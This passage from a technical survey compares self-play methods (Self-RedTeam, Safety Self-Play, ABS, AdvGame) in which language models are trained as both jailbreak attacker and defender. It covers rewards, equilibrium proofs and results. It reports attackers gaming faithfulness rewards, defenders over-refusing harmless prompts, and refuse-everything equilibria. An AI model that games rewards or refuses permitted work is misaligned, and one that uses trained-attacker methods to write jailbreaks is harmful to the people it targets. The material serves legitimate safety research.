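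where ρ_t is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good token has become 1 + ε times as probable, the loss offers no reason to raise it further in that step. E averages over tokens from both roles, so each update adjusts the same weights for attacking and defending at once.

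The learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ over 300 training steps. The researchers kept the same settings when they moved from Llama to Qwen.

### Fine-tuning on the model's earlier answers

The game does not reward the defender for full or well-written answers. After self-play alone, the abliterated Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval shrank to a quarter of its former length. Liu and colleagues therefore added optional supervised fine-tuning.

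The data consists of 30,000 harmless prompts, half from WildJailbreak and half from HelpSteer3, a collection of general requests. The starting model answers each prompt in its usual way. In a fresh session, it receives the prompt and its answer and writes reasoning that might have led to that answer. The researchers combine the prompt, reasoning and answer into one example. They use classifiers to discard harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which make up less than 3% of the total.

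During self-play, the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer for each prompt. Each update combines the gradient from these examples with the gradient from the game. This fine-tuning trains the model to answer ordinary requests as it did before, but in the format that the game requires. Because the model wrote the reasoning after the answer, the examples show what reasoning before an answer should look like but provide no evidence that it helps.

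### How each side learned

The defender had no safety training at the start, so it lost most exchanges. It then won more and more of them by avoiding harmful responses and refusing the right prompts. The attacker improved at first, but its success rate fell as the defender caught up.

For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. This attacker kept succeeding, but only about half of its rewrites still matched the label of their seed. Half the seeds were harmful, so an attacker that made every prompt harmful would match the label 50% of the time.

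The rewards can explain this. Take a harmless seed, with h and f again set to 1. Let b be the probability that a harmful prompt gets a harmful response, and u the probability that the defender refuses a disguised harmless one. Assume also that the defender refuses every harmful prompt it does not comply with. If the attacker keeps the seed harmless, it can expect −2 + 2u + v. If it turns the seed into a harmful request, it can expect 4b − 2 − v. Staying faithful pays only when

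v > 2b − u

Against a fixed defender that complies with everything, b is 1 and u is 0, so v would have to exceed 2. Against a trained defender with b and u both at 0.1, any v above 0.1 is enough. As the defender learns to resist harmful prompts, cheating earns less reward, so a smaller faithfulness reward is enough to outweigh it.

With the abliterated Llama, a defender trained alone on fixed prompts had a higher ASR than the self-play defender on most of the safety benchmarks. It had looked better during training, when it soon gave almost no harmful responses and refused more accurately. But the two defenders' training curves are hard to compare because they show results against different prompts.

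Because the two roles shared weights, the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks. In a sample from steps 100 to 200 of training, the attacker based on the ordinary Llama model refused 25.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the abliterated version and about 0.1% for the Qwen models. One checkpoint declined to rewrite a harmless question about the history of the Khmer Rouge.

Liu and colleagues first called the attacker's refusals an emergent safety feature. In a later version of the paper, they attribute them to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse, which better fits the low Qwen figures. They also point out that the ordinary Llama model became safer despite the refusals. But a refused rewrite gives the defender no real attack to practise on, so about a quarter of the attacker's turns were largely wasted.

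Results also varied between runs. Across eight checkpoints of the abliterated Llama with the extra fine-tuning, the ASR on WildJailbreak averaged 24.0%, with a reported spread of ±8.1 percentage points.

### What online self-play costs

Because one model plays both roles, self-play needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone. Training takes longer, though, since the model also has to write the attacks and learn from them.

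| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender alone | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Defender alone, with fine-tuning | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Liu and colleagues report an overhead of 44–48% before the extra fine-tuning. This roughly matches the 50% increase in training texts, so each text takes about as long as before. Adding fine-tuning eliminates the gap on Llama, a result they stress, but on Qwen, self-play with fine-tuning still took 15% longer.

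These runs are short compared with those of the alternating methods. An earlier draft gave an average of 10 to 15 hours per experiment, using four A100 GPUs for the model and four smaller ones for the judge. DuoGuard takes longer than that to generate a single batch from its much larger set of seeds.

### Replaying past failures

Self-RedTeam learns from each attack once and then discards it, so the defender can forget how to block a method that the attacker has stopped using. Ma and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping old attackers. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model for both roles but trains it on a mix of fresh attacks and old exchanges that went badly.

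The seeds are 5,000 harmful goals, with no harmless ones. A language model with a written list of prohibited uses scores each response from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. If S is the score, the rewards are

r_attacker = (S − 1) / 4

r_defender = (5 − S) / 4

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1. The incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game, because adding a constant to a player's reward does not change which action is best.

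A safe redirection earns the same reward here as a refusal. But training includes no harmless seeds, so a defender that refused everything would receive a perfect score.

The memory has two parts. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the system stores the harmful goal so that the attacker can try it again. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the system stores the attack prompt so that the defender can face it again. Once both parts hold more than a batch of eight items, the system starts adding stored items to the training. It chooses those with the highest priority,

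priority = (1 − r̄) + c · √( ln N / (n + 1) )

where r̄ is the item's latest reward, n is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the number of items in that part of the memory, and c is √2. The rule comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) approach, which balances what has looked worthwhile so far against what the system has rarely tried.

In practice the second term mostly determines the priority. If scores are whole numbers, a stored item has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so the first term is 1 or 0.75. Each part of the memory levelled off at around 80 items. At that size, a never-replayed partial failure gets a priority of about 3.7, and a complete failure replayed three times gets about 2.5. The system therefore mostly replays the items it has replayed least often.

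After each replay, the system updates the item's reward and removes the item if the reward has reached 0.5. This removed most early failures, so by the end the memory held mainly recent ones. DuoGuard, by contrast, keeps every text that its classifier got wrong. Removal keeps the memory small, but the defender can become vulnerable again to a removed attack, and the system will detect this only if the attacker finds that attack again.

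The threshold also excludes attacks that draw a response with a score of 3, which Wang and colleagues count as successful when they test the finished model. Such a response gives the defender exactly 0.5, so the attack either never enters the memory or is removed from it as solved.

Without the memory, the attacker's and defender's rewards oscillated around 0.5, one rising as the other fell. Wang and colleagues interpret this as each role adapting to its latest opponent and forgetting what it had learned before. With the memory, both rewards tended to rise. On fresh exchanges the two rewards add up to 1, so they cannot both rise there. The increase presumably comes from replays, in which each role retries what it failed at earlier. It shows that the model solves old problems, but not that both roles became stronger against new opponents.

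### How well the replay worked

Wang and colleagues tested the defenders against six published attack methods, ranging from role-play prompts to gradient-based searches. They filtered the test goals out of the training set. The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over the six methods.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 3 8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
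| MART | 12.9 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Self-play with two separate models | 6.2 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Self-play without replay | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Self-play with random replay | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Full Safety Self-Play | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 or 6.5 |

Self-play accounts for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR), and replay lowers it further. Removing replay raised the ASR for every combination of model and attack method. The priority rule helped less consistently. It roughly halved the remaining ASR on Qwen and Llama compared with random replay, but random replay did slightly better on Mistral against three of the six methods. Vicuna has two final figures because the paper reports the success rate of one attack as 5.1% in its main results and 10.1% in its ablation results.

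Using two separate models made the defence worse throughout. This is some evidence for sharing weights, although the paper does not explain how the two set-ups were matched for compute or tuning.

Wang and colleagues test Safety Self-Play with the same scoring method they used to train it, which may give it an advantage over defences that never trained on those scores. They also did not compare it with Self-RedTeam, and the two papers use different judges and attacks, so their figures do not show which system is safer.

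After training on Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker succeeded 59.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, two commercial models from 2024 that it had never played against. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety, reached 57.5% and 32.0%.

The defender became less capable. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.6 to 87.2, and Llama's fell from 84.5 to 75.3. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 4 to 8 points on the three models tested. These models also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Four other defences refused 28% to 36%, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the models before training, so the effect of self-play on over-refusal is unknown.

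## What the equilibrium argument proves, and the objection to shared weights

Liu and colleagues support Self-RedTeam with experiments and a theorem that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt the attacker could send. Natasha Jaques, one of the paper's two advising authors, presented this result to a wider audience in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025). Jaques contrasted it with current safety techniques, which offer no guarantees, and described the game as a step towards models whose safety can be proved.

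Other researchers have objected that a model that refuses everything may also satisfy the theorem, and that an attacker sharing weights with the defender may be too weak to test it.

### The theorem in plain steps

The theorem concerns a simpler game than the one used in training. The attacker picks a policy π_A for writing prompts, and the defender picks a policy π_D for responding to them. A judge gives each prompt x and response y a reward r between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high reward and the attacker wants a low one:

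min over π_A max over π_D of E[ r(x, y) ]

An unsafe response scores −1, a safe response scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores exactly 0. Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reward is at least 0 for every prompt. The proof takes four steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker.
2. At equilibrium, the defender cannot gain by changing its policy alone. Its average reward, V, must therefore be at least the 0 it could get by refusing everything.
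3. The attacker cannot gain by changing alone either. If some prompt gave the defender less than V, the attacker could send that prompt every time and do better, so there is no such prompt.
4. Every prompt therefore gives the defender at least V, which is at least 0.

Liu and colleagues use the same comparisons in a proof by contradiction. The conclusion covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because step 3 depends only on what the attacker could send. Training on a static red-team set gives no such assurance, because the set cannot change to include prompts that the defender handles badly.

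### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not guarantee this. Their trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, so it was far from the safe equilibrium the theorem describes. *DACE* (2026), a later method for keeping attacks varied, attributes such shortfalls to the huge number of possible policies and to opponents that keep changing. Training settles into a state where the attacker repeats a few successful patterns and the defender has forgotten earlier attacks.

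The second assumption is that the judge is right. "Safe" in the theorem means only that the judge gives the response a reward of 0 or more. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium could produce it every time.

The third assumption is that a refusal scores 0. Liu and colleagues call a bare refusal safe but low in quality, and they note that many reward models rate helpfulness as well as harm. But their training rewards do not score every refusal 0. The defender gains h for avoiding harm, and it gains f if it was right to refuse or answer and loses f if it was wrong. It therefore earns h + f for refusing a harmful prompt and h − f for refusing a harmless one.

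The proof still holds despite this if h is larger than f. Refusing then always scores above 0, so steps 1 and 2 still hold. Any harmful response scores below 0, even one to a harmless prompt, which earns f − h. If h and f are equal, a harmful response to a harmless prompt scores 0, so a reward of 0 no longer proves that a response is safe. If f is larger, refusing everything can score below 0, and step 1 fails. Liu and colleagues do not give their values for h and f. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms with h = 1 and f = 0.5, which meets the condition.

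Training also adds rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewrites, and these rewards are not zero-sum. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on the policies each side may use. The attacker must be able to produce both harmful and harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless queries. The extra rewards act as penalties for breaking these limits, and infinitely large penalties would enforce them exactly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the game with these limits.

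The equilibrium argument doesn't quite work, because step 1 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the limits forbid. Step 3 has a similar problem, since it lets the attacker send a single harmful prompt every time.

A modified proof could compare the defender with one that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one, and let the attacker change only its rewrites of harmful seeds. The same steps then show that no permitted rewrite of a harmful seed scores below 0. But this proof works only if the permitted defenders include one that can tell all harmful prompts from all harmless ones, which is much of what the training is supposed to achieve. The guarantee also covers only prompts that a permitted attacker could write, and real attackers may write others.

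As evidence that the penalties are large enough, Liu and colleagues note that the defender avoided harm in nearly 100% of its training exchanges. Those exchanges were against its own attacker, so they cannot rule out that a different attacker would have done better.

### Can a safe average hide unsafe answers?

Liu and colleagues write the proof as if the defender had one response to each prompt. Language models sample their responses, so the reward for a prompt is an average over the possible responses. Wen and colleagues object that this average can be at least 0 even when some individual responses are unsafe.

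Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer one time in ten, for −1, and an excellent safe answer otherwise, for +1. Its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which satisfies the theorem comfortably. More generally, let m be the best reward that a safe response to the prompt can earn, and let u be the probability of an unsafe one. The average can be at least 0 only if

(1 − u) · m − u ≥ 0, or u ≤ m / (1 + m)

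If m is 1, the defender could give unsafe answers half the time. If m is 0, u must be 0, because no safe answer scores high enough to offset an unsafe one. The theorem therefore does exclude rare unsafe answers to prompts for which no safe response scores better than a refusal.

Whether harmful prompts are like this depends on the judge. If the judge scores every safe response to them 0, the guarantee is strict. If it scores a good deflection 0.5, the theorem alone allows unsafe answers up to a third of the time. Rewarding deflection therefore weakens this particular guarantee, even though deflection is usually more useful than a flat refusal.

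Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter condition, the subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. If the defender sometimes gave a response that scored below the best available, it could raise its average score by giving the best one instead. So at this equilibrium, every response the defender might give earns the maximum score for its prompt. That maximum is at least 0 because a refusal or other safe fallback scores at least 0.

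An ordinary Nash equilibrium already has this property for prompts that the attacker sends, because a worse response to any of them would lower the defender's average. It does not guarantee the property for prompts that the attacker leaves out, which still matter because the model's users may send them.

The stricter condition is also harder to reach. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it can approach the condition but not meet it exactly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Their training only approximates it, by updating one player at a time while the other stays fixed.

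An approximate equilibrium still gives some protection. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. Step 2 of the proof then gives V ≥ −ε, and step 3 gives every prompt an average reward of at least −2ε. Where the best safe reward is 0, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most 2ε. But nobody can calculate ε without finding the best possible attack on the defender, which is the problem that red-teaming was meant to solve.

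### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

The theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem's equilibria range from a defender that refuses every prompt to an "oracle" that refuses only when it should and otherwise gives the best possible answer.

A game with two choices on each side is enough to show the problem. The attacker sends either a harmful or a harmless prompt. The defender either refuses everything or discerns, meaning it refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. The table gives the defender's reward, and the attacker's reward is its negative.

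| Attacker sends | Defender refuses everything | Defender discerns |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful prompt | 0 | 0 |
| A harmless prompt | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts and the defender refuses everything. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to harmless prompts, and the defender would gain nothing by becoming discerning, since it never receives a prompt it could usefully answer. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same attacker and the discerning defender also form a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker would lose 1 by sending a harmless prompt.

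The defender's reward is 0 in both equilibria, so a useful model earns the same as a useless one. Wen and colleagues' stricter condition would rule out refusing everything here, because the best response to a harmless prompt is to answer it. But a defender that never sees a harmless prompt in training has no chance to learn this.

Self-RedTeam avoids the problem by controlling the seed prompts. If half of all prompts must be harmless, a defender that refuses everything still averages 0, while one that refuses only harmful prompts averages 0.5, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium.

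The actual mix is slightly more robust than that, because Liu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite only half the seeds. Even if the attacker cheated by making all its rewrites harmful, a quarter of the prompts would remain harmless, and discerning would average 0.25 in the simple game. The training rewards also favour discernment directly.

La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model of the game. A footnote describes this as "without loss of generality", but the seeds are what breaks the tie. Their proof instead assumes an attacker so hostile that no defence can earn more than 0, and considers only attackers close to that one. Here D is the total variation distance, half the summed differences between two attackers' probabilities for each prompt. For any defender,

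| V(π_A, π_D) − V(π_A′, π_D) | ≤ 2 · D(π_A, π_A′)

A small change in the attacker can therefore change the defender's reward only slightly. But the distance between harmful prompts alone and an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts is at least 0.5, so the bound allows the reward to change by 1, the most a defender can earn in the game. The result shows that refusing everything is a danger in the game without seeds, but not that Self-RedTeam's training has such an equilibrium.

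The danger is clearest when the game contains no harmless prompts. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the defender gets −1 for harm and 0 otherwise. A defender that always refuses gets the best possible score, 0, against every attacker, provided that a conversation made up entirely of refusals is never harmful. Liu and Jaques co-wrote the paper, so proponents and critics of the equilibrium argument now agree on its limits.

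That paper proposes making safety a condition and usefulness the goal:

max over defenders that never fail of min over harmless goals of E[ helpfulness ]

A defender that refuses everything qualifies as safe but scores 0 for helpfulness, so any equally safe defender that can help with every harmless goal scores higher. The formula sets a better target than equilibrium alone, but it does not provide a way to check that a real model never fails.

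Harmless seeds remove the incentive to refuse everything, but some over-refusal can remain. A defender that cannot tell a disguised harmful prompt from a disguised harmless one may still do best by refusing both.

### The argument that shared weights weaken the attacker

In shared-model self-play, every update to the attacker also changes the defender. Wen and colleagues say this inevitably causes gradient conflicts, in which the two roles push the same weights in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues describe this conflict as an advantage because it forces the model to become both a creative attacker and a robust defender. Neither paper measures the conflict.

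La Malfa and colleagues try to derive its effects. They write π for the shared model in both roles, and ∇ for the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The combined update is then

E[ r(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(y|x) − ∇ log π(x) ) ]

The first term trains the defender and the second trains the attacker. If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles well, and so becomes consistent with itself instead of discovering stronger attacks.

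If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more probable and the harmful response less probable. The objection to shared weights is that making both changes to the same weights at once is likely to leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground", mediocre in both roles.

Most of this would also happen with two separate models. An attacker with its own weights would also improve by writing fewer of the attacks that failed and more of those that worked, and its gradient would contain the same term.

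The derivation also treats the model as having one distribution over texts. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes according to π(x | seed, attacker instructions), while the defender responds according to π(y | x, defender instructions). La Malfa and colleagues omit the instructions in the same footnote where they omit the seeds. But a language model can behave very differently under different instructions, so making a harmful prompt more probable under the attacker's instructions need not make a harmful response more probable under the defender's.

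There is also a smaller mathematical problem. La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the negative of the defender's, with the same weights in both, so the full gradients of the two objectives would always cancel. Their formula is correct only if each role's gradient covers the text that role wrote and ignores the effect on the other role's text. The training works this way, but the definitions do not match it.

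A narrower objection that still holds is that training with shared weights can stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, where the safety theorem does not apply. Training with separate weights stops only when both players' gradients are zero, but shared weights can also stop changing when the two gradients are equal and opposite, even though each role could still improve by itself. How much this matters depends on how strongly the gradients conflict in practice.

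*Reflections and Fragments* compares the attacker's and defender's gradients in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, using 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. For each conversation, the researchers calculated both gradients on the same weights and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are perpendicular.

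The average on harmful goals was about −0.01. Two-thirds of the conversations had a negative value, compared with the half expected by chance. Applying both updates to the same weights reduced the squared length of the updates' sum by 0.9%. The conflict was therefore systematic but very small.

A control experiment linked this result to the opposing rewards. When the researchers ignored the rewards and trained each role to make its own text more probable, the average was +0.059. Without the rewards, then, training on the two roles' texts moved the weights in slightly similar directions, and adding the opposing rewards made those directions conflict.

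The size of the conflict also depended on how the researchers assigned credit. Their main method scored progress at every turn of the conversation. With only a final verdict, the average on harmful goals was −0.057, almost six times as large as with the main method. Self-RedTeam also scores each exchange only once, so this figure may be the better guide to the conflict there. Gradients from single conversations are also noisy, and averaging over a batch could reveal a stronger conflict. The measurements support the claim that the two roles interfere with each other, but they don't establish that the interference is strong enough to produce a weak attacker.

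### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which separates the roles without training two full models. The original model stays frozen, and each role has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the frozen model's behaviour.

The adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W in the model, the attacker uses W + ΔW_A and the defender uses W + ΔW_D. Each ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries than W. Training changes only the thin matrices. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapter adds about 250 million weights, or 1.8%, and a full run takes five hours on three H200 chips.

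The rest follows Self-RedTeam closely, with the same instructions, source of seeds and judge. The attacker and defender still learn from exchanges with each other, but an update to the attacker can no longer overwrite anything the defender has learned.

*Reflections and Fragments* proves a modest version of this benefit. If the attacker stays fixed and the defender takes a small enough step along its own gradient, the defender's average reward rises. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, and it covers only one step at a time. The paper notes that this result does not imply that training reaches an equilibrium or produces a safe model.

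### Stronger attackers, with some reservations

La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers by giving each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite. In one test, the target was the original Qwen2.5 model of the same size. In another, ABS attackers faced Self-RedTeam defenders, and Self-RedTeam attackers faced ABS defenders. GPT-5.4 classified each response by whether it gave substantial harmful help.

| Attacker | Target | ASR at 3B | ASR at 7B |
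|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Original Qwen model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |

The ABS attackers did 17 and 15 percentage points better against the original models. With only 100 requests, the margin of error on those differences is roughly 12 and 10 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

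The cross-play results are harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender change between the last two rows. La Malfa and colleagues infer that the Self-RedTeam defender is much more permissive, but it also faced the stronger attacker. At 7B, the ABS attacker's success rate fell from 24% against the original model to 18% against the Self-RedTeam defender, a drop of a quarter. The Self-RedTeam attacker's rate fell from 9% against the original model to 6% against the ABS defender, a drop of a third, or three requests. Most of the gap between 18% and 6% could therefore come from the attackers.

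Part of the 3B difference has little to do with how clever the attacks were. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to examine the attacks and found that the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable prompt. It produced advice about making a prompt more detailed, which gave the target nothing harmful to answer. At 7B, the Self-RedTeam attacker usually wrote a coherent prompt, but it was short and poorly disguised. Its attacks averaged 90 tokens, compared with 251 for ABS. The 7B result is better evidence of a weaker attacker, though it does not show that shared weights caused the weakness.

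### Mixed results for the defenders

A stronger attacker is useful in training only if it produces a better defender. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, that La Malfa and colleagues measured on disguised harmful prompts.

| Size | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 |
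| 3B | ABS | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| 7B | Original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| 7B | ABS | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| 14B | Original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| 14B | ABS | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

ABS was clearly safer at 3B, and the two methods were about equal at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the paper's seven safety measures, including three of the four shown here. On WildGuardTest's plain harmful prompts, the original model had an ASR of 1.7%, which Self-RedTeam reduced to 0.5% and ABS raised slightly to 2.2%. ABS did better on DAN and on StrongREJECT, where it safely handled 74.8% of the forbidden prompts, compared with 70.1% for Self-RedTeam.

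ABS lost its lead in the larger models, which suggests that sharing weights is not a serious obstacle at every scale. A large model may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart. Alternatively, training that changes all the weights may do more harm to small models. At 3B, Self-RedTeam lowered the average score on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS left it at 73.8%. Small adapters could limit that damage whether or not the roles shared them.

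The baseline, Self-RedTeam, also looks weaker here than in its original paper. For the 3B model, Liu and colleagues reported that it cut the ASR on WildJailbreak from 86.6% to 53.9%, while La Malfa and colleagues found a fall from 94.9% to only 88.5%. Different test settings could explain much of this gap, but the gap makes the size of ABS's lead at 3B less certain.

ABS training was sometimes unstable. One 7B run with larger adapters was working normally after 50 steps, but by step 100 its ASR had reached 80.7% on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts and 100% on WildJailbreak. The model also answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it had not simply become compliant. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models produced nonsense, typically a long string of exclamation marks. Some of the apparent attack successes were probably nonsense that the tests did not count as a refusal.

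The 7B results in the table come from a run that used smaller adapters and stayed stable. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that larger models need careful tuning to avoid collapse, which offsets some of the savings in computation.

### Did separating the roles make the difference?

ABS differs from Self-RedTeam in more than whether the attacker and defender share weights. It trains small adapters instead of the whole model, uses higher learning rates (the defender's is three times the attacker's), and sets a different limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. Any of these differences could affect how well each role learns.

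Wen and colleagues use two full models, but their comparison has the same difficulty because their method also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways. On WildGuardTest's disguised harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against their 7B defender and 25.5% of the time against Self-RedTeam. But they first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting prompts, using worked examples with reasoning from a stronger model. They also trained the players in alternation, 15 steps at a time, and removed the defender's private reasoning. They used Qwen3Guard both to train their defender and to score this test, whereas Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard.

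*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also keeps the two models' weights separate, but it changes the rewards so that the game is no longer zero-sum.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found in an ablation that one shared model defended better than two separate ones. This result is no more conclusive, because they did not explain how they matched the two set-ups.

A direct test would train one adapter for both roles and compare it with two adapters, using the same model, seeds, rewards and total number of trainable weights. The result tables for ABS contain no run with a shared adapter, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of giving each role its own weights from the effect of training fewer weights.

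## Separate attacker and defender models with rewards that are not opposites

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in that it trains separate models for attack and defence, and the attacker's reward is not the negative of the defender's. Anselm Paulus and colleagues developed the method at Meta and described it in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which they released in December 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026.

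Besides the conflict between gradients, Paulus and colleagues give a simpler reason for not sharing weights. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" is too strong, because writing a request for harmful help is different from providing it. But anyone who obtained a shared model would also have a trained jailbreak writer. With two models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

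Separate weights also let the attacker and defender start from different models. In the Llama experiments, the attacker started as the abliterated model and the defender as the ordinary one.

### Winning by provoking gibberish

The defender in AdvGame should deflect harmful requests and answer harmless ones directly. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game with this goal is too easy for the attacker. A defender that produces gibberish loses, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. The attacker can therefore earn rewards just by confusing the defender, which then learns little about resisting real jailbreaks.

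How serious this problem is depends on what the judge measures. Self-RedTeam's judge labels only harm and refusal, and gibberish would probably count as neither. With h and f set to 1, the attacker gets 0 when the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for compliance. When the defender answers a harmless prompt with gibberish, the defender gets the full +2, so the attacker gains nothing by causing it.

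AdvGame's solution is to swap the two criteria for the attacker, which scores higher when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. A gibberish response scores badly on both criteria, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The players are still rivals, because a readable response that complies more will usually deflect less.

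None of the paper's ablations restores zero-sum rewards, so the experiments don't show how much this change contributes to the results.

### How the judge picks winners

The judge compares outputs in pairs, because Paulus and colleagues expect language models to be better at choosing between two responses than at giving one response an accurate score. They connect these choices to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model,

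P(y beats y′) = σ( R(y) − R(y′) )

where R is an implicit reward that nobody has to calculate. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If R(y) is higher by 1, y wins about 73% of the time.

For the defender, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. For the attacker, it compares two prompts by the responses they produced. In both cases it is given the original seed but not the rewritten prompt. The attacker could exploit this by replacing one harmless question with another, so that the defender's correct answer would look like a deflection of the original. A separate check for faithfulness prevents this. A faithful rewrite always beats an unfaithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the system skips the seed.

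The example below uses the earlier pair of seeds, with invented responses. The better deflection wins for the harmful seed, and the more compliant response wins for the harmless one.

| Seed | Rewrite | First response | Second response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that deletes government files | A | Flat refusal | Explains how agencies protect files | Second |
| Program that deletes government files | B | Writes the program | Outlines how deletion works, with one usable detail | Second |
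| Program that reads public files | C | Writes the program | Writes part of it | First |
| Program that reads public files | D | Flat refusal | Says where to find the files, but gives no code | Second |

The judge chooses between the attacker's rewrites by comparing only their winning responses, using the opposite criterion. B beats A because B's winning response gives more of the harmful help, and D beats C because D's winning response avoids the harmless request. B also produced a complete program, but that response lost, so the attacker gets no credit for it.

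Paulus and colleagues call this approach optimistic because the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. In their ablation, this approach also led to a slightly better final defender.

The judge's instructions for harmful seeds include a scale from 0 to 10. Direct answers and unreadable text get 0–2, flat refusals 3–5, and good deflections 8–10. A response that stays informative but leaks minor operational details gets 6–7, more than a flat refusal. If the defender had answered B once with a refusal and once with the leaky outline, it would have learned to prefer the outline. The scale discourages unhelpful refusals, but it can also train the defender to give away small pieces of harmful information.

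### Two losses and one training loop

Both models learn by DPO. The defender's loss, L_D, is the usual DPO loss for the winning and losing responses to a rewritten prompt. The attacker π_A learns from pairs of prompts instead. It has a winning prompt x⁺ and a losing prompt x⁻ for each seed s, and it minimises

L_A = −log σ( β · [ log π_A(x⁺|s)/π_A,ref(x⁺|s) − log π_A(x⁻|s)/π_A,ref(x⁻|s) ] )

The reference models are the two starting models, and β is 0.1. Each loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. Doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers it only to 0.63, so the models can move far from where they started.

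The models being trained don't write the training texts themselves. Two slowly changing copies write them instead. After every step, each copy's weights θ̄ move a little towards the current weights θ:

θ̄ ← 0.95 · θ̄ + 0.05 · θ

This is an exponential moving average, and a copy takes about 14 steps to absorb half of a lasting change. (The paper's formula puts the 0.95 on the new weights, but Paulus and colleagues call it a decay rate and describe the copies as lagging behind, which implies the version above.) DPO tolerates this lag because it can learn from texts that another model wrote.

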